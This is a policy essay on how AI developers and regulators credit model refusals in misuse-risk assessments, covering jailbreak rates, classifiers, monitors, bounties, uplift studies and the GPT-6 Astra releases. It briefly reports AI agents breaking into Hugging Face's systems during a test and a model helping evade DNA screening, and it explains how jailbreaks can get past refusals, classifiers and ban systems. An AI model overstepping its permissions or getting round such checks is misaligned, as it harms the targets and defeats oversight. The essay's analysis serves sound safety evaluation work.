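| One trick, used in 1% of attempts, defeats all | 1.8% | 1.1% | 41% |
| One trick causes every miss | 10% | 10% | None |

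Refusal misses 10% of attempts in every row, but its contribution ranges from 90% to zero. An assessor therefore can't determine from a refusal rate measured in isolation how much refusal adds to a service that already has other protections.

Misusers can also try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of getting through, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer bans the person after 20 attempts and they can't open another account, the chance is 2%.

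There is some evidence that refusals and classifiers fail in different ways. Anthropic applied various known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions, and its new classifiers blocked either the prompt or the answer in 99.7% of about 10,000 cases. If jailbreaks that defeat refusals usually defeated classifiers too, that figure would have been much lower. But attackers developed many of these jailbreaks when few models had such classifiers. Someone who knows about both layers will look for a jailbreak that works on both, and Anthropic expected attackers to adapt.

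The layers' failures may also overlap. Anthropic's classifiers are language models, so they may share some weaknesses of the model they protect. A request convincingly disguised as ordinary research may get past the model, the classifier and the monitor. In the system Clymer and colleagues describe, the developer bans people for repeated suspicious requests, which it detects partly through the classifiers. A jailbreak that gets past the classifiers could therefore also help the user avoid a ban.

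Layers can also fail together because of an ordinary mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's disclosure in August 2026 that its biological classifiers had not run for eleven months on the platforms that about 50,000 people used to give feedback on its models. A single setting, meant for internal use only, had switched off both the blocking and the logging. An assessor who multiplied the miss rates of the classifiers and the monitoring would have badly underestimated the chance that both would miss misuse in those conversations.

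Anthropic later had one of its models search the conversations for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, nearly all of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company thought it more likely that other problems of this kind had gone unnoticed. Refusal may also be worth keeping as a backup to stronger layers. In this case, the setting didn't change the models' weights, so any refusals Anthropic had trained into them would still have worked.

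The layers' failures are probably neither independent nor completely overlapping. Anthropic's figures don't show how often one attempt defeats refusal, classifier and monitor together, so we can't use them to estimate the overlap more precisely. Testing the layers together, as Clymer and colleagues propose, removes the need to guess how much refusals and classifiers overlap. But even a joint test would miss a setting that someone had switched on in only part of the real service.

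### Bypasses that testers have not found

However long a red team works, it can't show that no bypass exists. In an early study, 405 people whom Anthropic had invited spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a model protected by classifiers. None found a universal jailbreak that got answers to most of the questions about as detailed as an unprotected model's. If people find such jailbreaks at a constant rate, finding none in 3,000 hours means, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about one per 1,000 hours (3 ÷ 3,000). But if members of the public with similar skills spent 100,000 hours on the same system, they might still find as many as 100.

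Defenders of the layered view can accept this, but reply that a bypass does less harm when it takes a long time to find, costs a lot to obtain, or exposes its user. They would add that a bypass that yields a single vague answer is much less useful than a universal jailbreak. Anthropic has drafted a framework for grading jailbreaks by severity.

Delay reduces harm because some people give up, as in the example of 100 misusers, and because it gives the developer time to make repairs. Anthropic expected a good public jailbreak to be available on at most one day in five to ten. Someone who relied on public jailbreaks and needed the model's help on 30 separate days would therefore have to spread the work over at least 150 to 300 days. However, someone who could collect everything in one day would only have to wait for the next jailbreak. Anthropic recognised that a novice might get a plan from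 the model quickly and carry it out without further help. It thought this less likely than a long exchange, but said it could not be confident.

The effort needed to find a jailbreak matters because few novices can spend 50 hours doing what only four of 339 people managed. They could try to buy a jailbreak instead, but whoever finds one can claim Anthropic's bounty rather than sell it to them. The bounty pays $26,000 for 50 hours' work, or $520 an hour, and the developer can then repair the weakness. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers also buy jailbreaks on the black market whenever novices could afford them. A seller with many customers risks one of them reporting the jailbreak and collecting the bounty.

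The time and effort needed to get past safeguards may be falling quickly. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with people competing for bounties, using eight questions and three generations of its biological classifiers. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty contests had run for weeks or months. Anthropic can use the system to find weaknesses before misusers do. But if misusers get similar tools, a developer who estimates the delay from human testers could greatly overestimate it. In the earlier example, cutting the delay from 40 days to ten put the model well over its limit.

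The third part of the reply is that refusals can help with detection even when they eventually fail. A person whose request the model refuses has to try again, and each new attempt gives the developer another chance to spot them. If a monitor has an independent 5% chance of catching each harmful request, someone who makes 50 of them has about an 8% chance (0.95^50) of escaping notice. But if the jailbreak also hides the requests from the monitor, making 50 may be no riskier than making one.

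Developers catch some misusers. Anthropic (2026) described misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and biology, and said it used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. These cases show that detection can work in a hosted service, but not what share of misusers it catches.

Delay, cost and detection depend on the developer controlling the copy of the model that people use. In a footnote to its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic noted that it might be "difficult or impossible" for a model to pass the red-team tests if its weights were public. Even in a hosted service, these defences are less effective against someone who needs only a few answers, or who can piece together what they need from questions that seem harmless. Anthropic considered the second case unlikely because it had designed its classifiers to catch such attempts.

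## The case that misuse risk cannot be read from a model's answers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that examining the model is the wrong way to assess the risk of most misuse, whether or not its refusals are counted. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that the same answer can be useful or harmful depending on things a model usually can't find out: who asked for it, what they do with it and what defences they run into.

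### The same email, honest or criminal

The main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email might warn an employee about an urgent deadline. Nothing in the text is malicious, and many honest emails look just like it. The harm comes from the linked web page, which the criminal never has to show the model. To make sure that a model never wrote a phishing email, a developer would have to train it to refuse to write any emails.

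The general argument is that whether help is harmful depends on its context. A misuser can hide that context from the model, often by asking for one ordinary-looking step at a time. The model then can't tell the misuser's request from a legitimate one, so it must either refuse both and turn away honest users or answer both and help the misuser. More training can't fix this, because the information the model needs isn't in the request.

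This objection differs from the one about jailbreaks because the misuser doesn't have to get past the model's refusals. A model whose refusals never failed would still write the email. It could also help with disinformation even if it refused every request for a false statement, because someone could ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false content did.

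They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another. A reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person consented, so the example supported their own argument. They corrected the essay, but added that many developers sensibly refuse all requests for nude images, since users lose much less from this than they would if models refused to write any email.

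That correction makes the argument partly about how much legitimate use a developer is willing to lose, since it can always deal with missing context by refusing a whole category of requests. The essay treats this as an absurd sacrifice in biology, where a model would have to refuse all help with bioengineering. Anthropic later did something close to this when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how much researchers lost and how bad the attacks would have been.

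### How the argument has changed

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it. He thought blanket statements excluding either were unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that training models to refuse was not useless, so the disagreement was mostly about how much to expect from such training.

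*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, calls the brittleness of refusal training inherent and unlikely to be fixable. It considers giving the model more context, such as extensive personal information about the user, so that the model could judge intent better. The essay rejects this idea because the added access would violate the security principle that a program should have only the access it needs, and would create new ways to steal personal data. It concedes that refusals create friction for casual misusers, who may be most of the people who attempt misuse.

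Derek Thompson (2026) discussed Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that AI is a normal technology in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He thought AI's dangers could justify government limits on what companies sell, partly because even developers don't foresee all of a model's abilities. Kapoor and Narayanan answered in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that such limits would gain a few months at most, because open-weight models follow closely behind the best hosted ones. They preferred to invest in resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

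Kapoor and Narayanan have since become more worried about cyberattacks. In 2025 they wrote that advances in finding software vulnerabilities tended to favour defenders. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in this field, and thought it plausible that attackers would gain the advantage. By November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) described aligning models as one part of a broad portfolio of defences and resilience as the most neglected part, which is fairly close to O'Keefe's position.

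### Measuring what people can do

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) suggest assessing misuse risk by measuring a model's uplift over the tools people already have, rather than whether it ever produces dangerous text. They point out that red-teaming usually stops as soon as harmful text appears. It therefore doesn't show whether a person could have used the text or found the same thing with a search engine.

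Their experiment needs at least three conditions. People attempt a task with search engines and other ordinary tools, the model attempts it alone, and people attempt it with the model, through the interface that real users would have. The main result is a ratio:

U = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it

If 10% of people complete the task with ordinary tools and 30% complete it with the model, U is 3. If nobody can do the task unaided but some can with the model, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would give that result the highest level of scrutiny. The model's score when it works alone shows whether people added anything or just passed on its work.

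The ratio can mislead if an assessor reports it alone. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% also gives a U of 3, although it adds only 0.2 percentage points to the success rate instead of 20. To estimate expected harm, an assessor needs the difference between the two rates and the number of people likely to try.

Because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, Vaccaro and colleagues want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest increase that matters. They give a fivefold increase as an example. For a weapon that could kill thousands, a doubling might matter too, and researchers would need a larger study to detect it.

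In principle, this method could account for refusals correctly, because U falls if they keep people from completing the task but not if people easily get around them. But researchers can't ethically ask people to build a weapon, so they use safe tasks that call for similar skills, which a model has little reason to refuse. An uplift study may therefore provide good evidence about a model's abilities but almost none about its refusals, unless the researchers choose tasks that trigger them. Uplift trials have also given mixed results so far.

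Uplift leaves out the defences a misuser would meet after getting a model's help. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which Narayanan and Kapoor helped write, sets out a way to assess marginal risk that accounts for existing defences and how they are likely to adapt. Its method also involves checking how well a hosted model's safeguards work before assuming that hosting is safer. Using this method, the two found that open models added little risk by automating the search for software vulnerabilities, but substantial risk by generating sexual images of people without their consent. Their later worries about cyberattacks suggest that the first finding may no longer hold.

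*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that, under this approach, a model with fixed abilities can be above the threshold for unacceptable risk in one society and below it in another, because societies differ in how much harm they can absorb. A developer therefore could not determine whether such a model was safe to release by testing only the model.

Assessors can also model an attack step by step to see where more defence would help most, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes. Its companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk through the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. They did not consistently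 help skilled attackers more than unskilled ones. The paper advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers, but its results are a reason to be careful with any estimate that assumes one kind of attacker always gains most.

### Protecting the targets

On this view, most of the effort to prevent misuse should go where misusers do their damage. For phishing, that means email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and staff training. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of synthetic DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks.

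Like supporters of layered safeguards, they also see value in monitoring hosted models. An analyst who reviews an account can read hundreds of requests together and may know about an attack that followed, whereas a model has to judge each request as it arrives. The risk of a ban or prosecution may also deter some people. In 2024, however, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that developers had published too little to show how well monitoring worked.

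Some security writers now argue that it is too late to keep capable models from attackers. Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, thinks hosted models used to deter attackers because the developer's logs could later expose their methods and targets. Attackers can run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines without anyone watching. Saxe wants the best models to reach defenders quickly, even if some attackers get them too.

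In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Tom Uren (2026) calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on tightening cybersecurity. He describes a hacker of questionable skill who used two hosted models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. The models flagged a total of ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren's explanation is that nobody can tell criminal hacking from legitimate security work without knowing the user's purpose. The case fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument well but Saxe's less well, since logging did not deter this hacker.

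Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* explains why restrictions on access get harder to maintain. Although the cost of training the best model keeps rising, the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly, so a government that wants to keep one dangerous ability out of circulation would have to watch more people and computers every year. Toner would instead use the period between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare.

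Restricting access for a limited time can help even if every restriction eventually fails. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access to Claude Mythos, which let them find and protect exposed systems before a broader release. Refusals might help in the same way if they kept most attackers from using a new ability for some months.

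Police can also disrupt the criminals who use AI, but the effect rarely lasts and the work has to be repeated. Uren reports that Operation Endgame, a multinational police campaign, took down 106 servers and domains belonging to one malware network in June 2026. Several networks that the campaign had disrupted earlier came back within about six months. The disruptions still forced the networks' customers to spend time finding replacements and made criminals warier of one another.

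Governments have not built many of these defences, which is a difficulty for the whole programme. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government's record on resilience is underwhelming, and that success would require new laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies. Supporters of layered safeguards expect developers to test refusals before counting them. An assessor should be equally strict about outside defences and give no credit for screening or patching that a government has only promised.

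### Attacks that need to succeed only once

Email filters became good over a couple of decades, as criminals sent enormous numbers of phishing emails and most of the filters' failures did little harm. Defences against engineered pandemics can't be improved through repeated failures, because each one could do too much harm. This is the most serious problem with relying mainly on defences outside the model.

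Suppose, with invented numbers, that outside defences stop 99% of attempts at any kind of misuse. If criminals attempt a million frauds a year for $500 each, 10,000 succeed and the victims lose $5 million, which society can bear. Suppose also that two groups a year attempt a biological attack that could kill a million people. The chance that at least one succeeds within ten years is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. If refusals prevented half of the attempts, that chance would fall to 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. Refusals that fail half the time might not be worth the inconvenience in an email assistant, but against these attacks they would prevent 100,000 deaths on average over the decade.

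Defence may also be harder than attack in biology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries most about biology for that reason and because of its potential for destruction, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). *Small models, big threats* (2026) also argues that using AI to design and release a biological weapon may be much easier than using it to produce a vaccine and get it to a population.

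Narayanan and Kapoor reply that information about such weapons is already online and that the hard part is the physical work. Controls that stop other bioterrorists from getting materials and equipment should also stop those who use AI. This is a good reason to strengthen the controls, but AI may increase the number of people who try to get past them. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says successful attacks are rare partly because people with the motive seldom have the expertise, and warns that AI could help more of them gain it. If ten times as many people reached the physical stage with the same skills as before, controls that stopped the same share of them would let ten times as many through.

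The controls also have gaps. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Richard Moulange described an experiment in which researchers got dangerous designs past the screening systems that DNA companies used. Better screening might catch those designs, but wider disease monitoring, new vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment could take years to put in place. Toner recommends all of these but concedes that there may not be enough time if AI advances very quickly.

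Assessments of the danger can also go out of date quickly. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a review co-written by Kapoor and first released in December 2024, found no immediate risk from the models of the time. By April 2025, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, OpenAI had concluded that its models were approaching the level at which they could make bioterrorism substantially more likely. This doesn't prove the review wrong, since the models had changed. But a government that waited for clear evidence of uplift before improving its defences could easily start too late, and in the meantime it would have to rely more on refusals and the other safeguards on hosted models.

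## Where company frameworks and public rules give refusal credit

Most AI company and government policies take the moderate position on when a developer may count its safeguards. The developer can't use refusals to make a model look less capable, but may cite them later as a reason the remaining risk is acceptable. The policies differ more in what the developer has to prove, and few specify how strong refusals must be.

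### Two reports at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI promises not to deploy models at either level until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For Critical models, it must also have safeguards in place during development.

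OpenAI's staff write one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. Refusals belong in the second report. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports, assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders on whether to deploy. If OpenAI trains a model to refuse more often, the model's capability rating should stay the same, but the group may judge the remaining risk to be lower.

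OpenAI keeps refusals from lowering a model's risk rating in two ways. In tests for the High level in biology, it counts refusals as correct answers. For the Critical level, it also reports results from a helpful-only variant, because it has trained its models to refuse many of the relevant tasks. OpenAI went further with its open-weight model gpt-oss, training away the refusals before release to estimate the worst case.

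The framework is much less specific about the second step. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, praises the clearer account of how tests and safeguards fit together but objects that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The Safety Advisory Group could accept a model that resists 60% of jailbreaks or insist on 99%, and either would be consistent with the promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk.

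OpenAI may make the standard more precise. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was under way. In that breach, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. A month later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework for them. But that document is about training runs, and a safety case for training wouldn't settle how much refusals should count when OpenAI releases a model.

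### Other developers' frameworks

Anthropic used to separate the two steps similarly. Under version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, testers had to assume that jailbreaks and theft of the weights were possible, and test models without the training that makes them refuse. Refusals could count only afterwards, as part of the protections Anthropic required at each AI Safety Level.

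The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on Risk Reports instead of a fixed set of protections for each level. Anthropic can include refusals in a report's overall argument, alongside classifiers and monitoring. This gives the company more freedom to decide how much credit refusals deserve, so it matters more who checks the argument. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report. The trust can also approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic selects.

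Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, is closer to OpenAI's. Once a model reaches a critical capability level, the company must write a safety case, and a governance body must find it adequate before general release. The company can cite safety training in that case, along with other measures such as filters and monitoring.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 considered capability and safeguards together when assigning a model to a risk tier. A model was in the critical tier if it would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack and Meta couldn't mitigate that risk in the planned deployment setting. This makes some sense for a company that has released many open-weight models, because the same model could be in one tier as a hosted service and in a higher one as a download. But an outsider who sees only the tier can't tell whether Meta thought the model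 was incapable or well protected.

xAI's framework of August 2025, with its limit of one answer in twenty restricted questions, gave refusals the most credit. As Stein-Perlman objected, a model could meet this limit and still help people who asked in a different way.

The limit also covers only how often people get help, not how useful that help is, and this would be true even if xAI's test questions were perfect. If a new model answered the same 4% of restricted questions as the old one but was ten times as useful to an attacker, it would pass just as easily, although the expected harm would be ten times as high.

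xAI did at least publish a number that outsiders could check, which is how Stein-Perlman was able to criticize it. OpenAI's wording is harder to fail. A better limit might combine the two approaches by setting a measurable standard for refusals under attack and making it stricter as the model's abilities grow.

### The EU, California and NIST

Governments borrowed much of this structure from the companies. GovAI traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act partly to frameworks developers had already written. As might be expected, the public rules usually allow refusals to count at the same point as the company frameworks do.

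The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to test their most capable models with methods strong enough to bring out what a realistic misuser could get from them, and to give outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only variant if one exists.

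The Code lists training a model to refuse as one possible safeguard. Signatories must make their safeguards robust to pressure such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, taking account of how they release the model. A hosted model's refusals might meet that standard, but an open-weight model's refusals seem very unlikely to, because people can easily train them away. The Code doesn't ban developers from releasing a capable model's weights, but a developer who did so would need some other reason to call the risk acceptable.

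SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, leaves more to the developer. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards and review, before deployment, whether those safeguards are adequate. The law doesn't mention refusals. A developer could probably satisfy this requirement with either xAI's approach or OpenAI's, provided it published the approach and followed it.

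NIST's draft guidelines, described earlier, are voluntary, but they are more specific about the evidence a developer needs before it counts a safeguard.

| Policy | Where refusals can count | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Residual risk, after the capability rating | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Required protections, after the capability test | Protections meet the standard for the model's level |
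| Anthropic, 2026 | Overall argument in a Risk Report | Anthropic explains its judgement, and the trust can request a review |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Safety case, after the model reaches a threshold | A governance body finds the case adequate |
| Meta, 2025 | The risk tier itself | Risk falls to a moderate level before release |
| xAI, 2025 | The limit for deployment | Model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions |
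| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Safeguards, before the developer accepts the risk | Safeguards withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks |
| NIST draft, 2025 | Residual risk | Developer has evidence that the safeguard works |
| California's SB 53 | Wherever the developer's framework puts them | Developer publishes the framework and follows it |

A developer can follow the public rules without showing that its model is safe. METR (2025) wrote a template framework that companies can adapt, based mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53. METR warned that it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels.

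OpenAI keeps its legal commitments in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that this new framework would explain how its practices fit the California law and the EU Code, while the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation. According to the new document, the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. The company's decisions about GPT-6 Astra, released in September, are easiest to follow through the Preparedness Framework.

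### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

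OpenAI had experts supervise Astra while it tried to break into widely used software, but didn't allow them to give it ideas. Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a browser. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also broke the defences of an operating system within 12 hours.

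The outside evidence was a little weaker. In tests for OpenAI by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI still made the cautious choice and gave Astra the higher rating.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports benchmark results from Daybreak Blue, a less restricted service for vetted defenders, rather than from the default service. When OpenAI asked for working demonstrations of security flaws, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks with its default safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Because of refusals, an assessor who used only the default service might have concluded that Astra could hardly write an exploit.

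Results obtained through Daybreak Blue may still understate what Astra can do. On a separate test of advanced cybersecurity requests, which included work outside the programme's purpose, the model fully completed only 3.5%. Any understatement made no difference to the rating, since Astra had already reached the highest level, but it could matter for a model closer to a threshold.

### What the release rested on

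The Critical rating meant that OpenAI had to show that its safeguards were good enough before it released Astra. It delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It was worried that people might use Astra for attacks, and that Astra might take harmful actions nobody had asked for. Refusals matter mainly for the first risk. For the second, OpenAI relied on training Astra to stay within its instructions and on a monitor that could stop it.

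OpenAI combined refusals with automated monitors, account bans and restricted access to limit misuse of Astra. It put more work into refusals than it had for GPT-5.6, where the main improvements had been to the surrounding system. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by about four-fifths.

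That comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage over earlier GPT models. OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts that other AI models had written to defeat those models, so it expected them to do badly. But it took half the prompts from an attacking model that it hadn't used to generate Astra's training data, so Astra is less likely to have merely learned to recognise one attacker's style.

The result also shows why OpenAI could not have relied on refusals alone. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one past Astra's refusals (1 − 0.915^10). Real attempts aren't independent, and most people don't have prompts as strong as these. Still, a determined attacker would probably get through, and the monitors would then have to stop them.

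The first of these monitors is a fast classifier that flags messages about biology or cybersecurity. It passes them to a slower model, which checks whether the answer is dangerous and can block it. In some higher-risk uses, another classifier tracks Astra's internal activity and pauses the answer if harmful content seems to be coming. The monitors also block some dual-use help that Astra hasn't been trained to refuse, such as large-scale searches for software flaws by people without vetted access.

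OpenAI also tested refusals and monitors together. Neither jailbreaks reported against earlier models nor systematic variations of known attacks produced a successful exploit on its benchmark. Its own automated search did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. One part of this search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours of computing time. Four outside companies, which could see which layer had blocked each attempt, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

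Those criteria are fairly demanding. A jailbreak has to get the model to provide help that OpenAI's policies prohibit, and the testers then measure how much of its skill the model retains. This is a sensible measure of danger, because some jailbreaks leave a model too impaired to be useful. But "none found" doesn't mean that every harmful request failed.

The biology results depend even more on who decides what counts as harmful. OpenAI tested Astra without its monitors and found that it handled 99.8% of severe requests and 97.0% of dual-use requests safely. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with safeguards on, using its own questions. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. Adding safeguards should improve Astra's results, so SecureBio's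 lower figure for refusals probably reflects a difference over which requests are dangerous or how to grade the answers.

OpenAI trained Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers, hoping to make the two less likely to fail on the same requests. This is the right aim, because refusals add little if they fail on the same requests as the other layers. But OpenAI's public results don't show how often the refusals and classifiers fail together.

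Refusal was clearly one of the main parts of the case for release, but OpenAI didn't publish a figure for its share. The gap between 2.4% and 92% shows how much the default safeguards withhold from ordinary users, but doesn't separate the effect of refusals from that of the monitors. The gap for GPT-5.6 Sol was nearly as large, between 5% and 90%, even though its refusals were much easier to jailbreak. So these tests show little about how the safeguards would perform against someone trying to defeat them.

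OpenAI could answer the question by also testing a helpful-only Astra behind the same monitors, as suggested earlier. Its full internal report may contain such a test, but the company published only a summary because some of the details could help attackers. That is a fair reason to withhold jailbreak details, but a much weaker reason to withhold how much each layer contributed.

### The missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra

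OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, and again rated it Critical for cybersecurity. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the company's explanation that it had applied its "strongest safeguards yet". OpenAI also disclosed that the new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks during development, and that it had adjusted which high-risk requests they refused. Mowshowitz credited OpenAI for reporting this plainly but thought the changes had only partly solved the problem.

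SecureBio found a larger change in biology. It received early access on October 26 and tested several versions of the model, including one with the biological classifiers switched off. One of its tests measures whether an AI agent will help someone evade DNA order screening. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request even without classifiers, but the new model refused only 2.1%.

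In some of the other 97.9% of cases, the model swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and then helped with the rest of the task. This resembles the safe-completions that OpenAI trains its models to give, and it reduces the immediate danger. SecureBio didn't count it as a refusal, because a person could apply the same help to a harmful sequence. That seems right, since the method was the dangerous part of the request.

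SecureBio reported the problem on October 30. A week later OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused 100% of the requests with the classifiers off. SecureBio finished its assessment on November 13, four days before the public release.

Every version with the full safeguards had blocked all of these requests from the start. If SecureBio had tested only the complete system, it would have recorded the same perfect score before and after the repair. The earlier argument for testing layers together was that this measures the safeguards people actually face. Here, SecureBio could not have learned from a joint test alone that one layer had almost disappeared. Assessors need to test layers both separately and together if they want to know what will happen when another layer fails.

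SecureBio says the missing refusals mattered because a jailbreak might get past the classifiers, or OpenAI might switch the classifiers off for a trusted customer. In the second case, refusals could be the only remaining safeguard that stops a request immediately. Anyone who stole the customer's account would face the same reduced protection.

The repair is good evidence that OpenAI treats refusals as a real safeguard, because it restored them even though the classifiers were already blocking every request in the test. It is weaker evidence that the new refusals are robust, because OpenAI had a week to fix a failure that SecureBio had described, and a model can learn to refuse one kind of request without becoming more likely to refuse similar ones. SecureBio's result also covers biology, while the Critical rating is for cybersecurity, so it can't show how much refusals contributed to the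 safety of the model's most dangerous abilities.

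## What tests of refusal-free variants show and what they miss

SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its classifiers off and found that the model's refusals were missing. A helpful-only variant is meant to have no refusals either. An estimate of a model's dangerous abilities will be too low if the variant still refuses or the testers don't draw out its full abilities, and too high if the test leaves out obstacles that a real misuser would face.

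### Making a model that doesn't refuse

Bowen and colleagues point out that a developer may not have a helpful-only variant left over from before safety training. If the developer teaches a model to be useful and to refuse dangerous requests at the same time, no finished assistant without refusals ever exists, and the developer has to make one by training or altering a separate copy. Making this copy adds a risk of theft, which Bowen and colleagues think developers can manage with good security and tight limits on who can use the copy.

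To measure the safety gap, testers give the refusal-free variant and the released model the same dangerous tasks. If the variant completes 80% of the tasks and the released model completes 5%, the gap is 75 percentage points. But that figure applies only to people who ask plainly and give up when the model refuses. If skilled attackers can get the released model to complete 60% of the tasks, its safeguards lower their success rate by only 20 points. Bowen and colleagues therefore also want developers to test how easily people can get around the safeguards.

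### Publishing results with and without safeguards

When Bowen and colleagues made their proposal in March 2025, few companies published test results for models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had compared the two in some detail for o1. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models, but didn't say how often that version still refused or report matching tests of the released models. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model contained no safety tests. Outside evaluators mostly tested released models, possibly because companies gave them nothing else.

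Bowen and colleagues want companies to give their full methods and results to a government body, which would publish a summary. At a minimum, the public would learn whether each model had crossed each capability threshold. Government safety agencies would also get access to the helpful-only variants to check the companies' claims themselves.

Bowen and colleagues compared four models from 2024, including the o1 and GPT-4o comparison described earlier. They had no helpful-only variants, so they estimated each model's dangerous knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the released models almost never refused. To test compliance, they had an AI model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a classifier labelled unsafe.

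| Model | Correct answers, multiple choice | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | about 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

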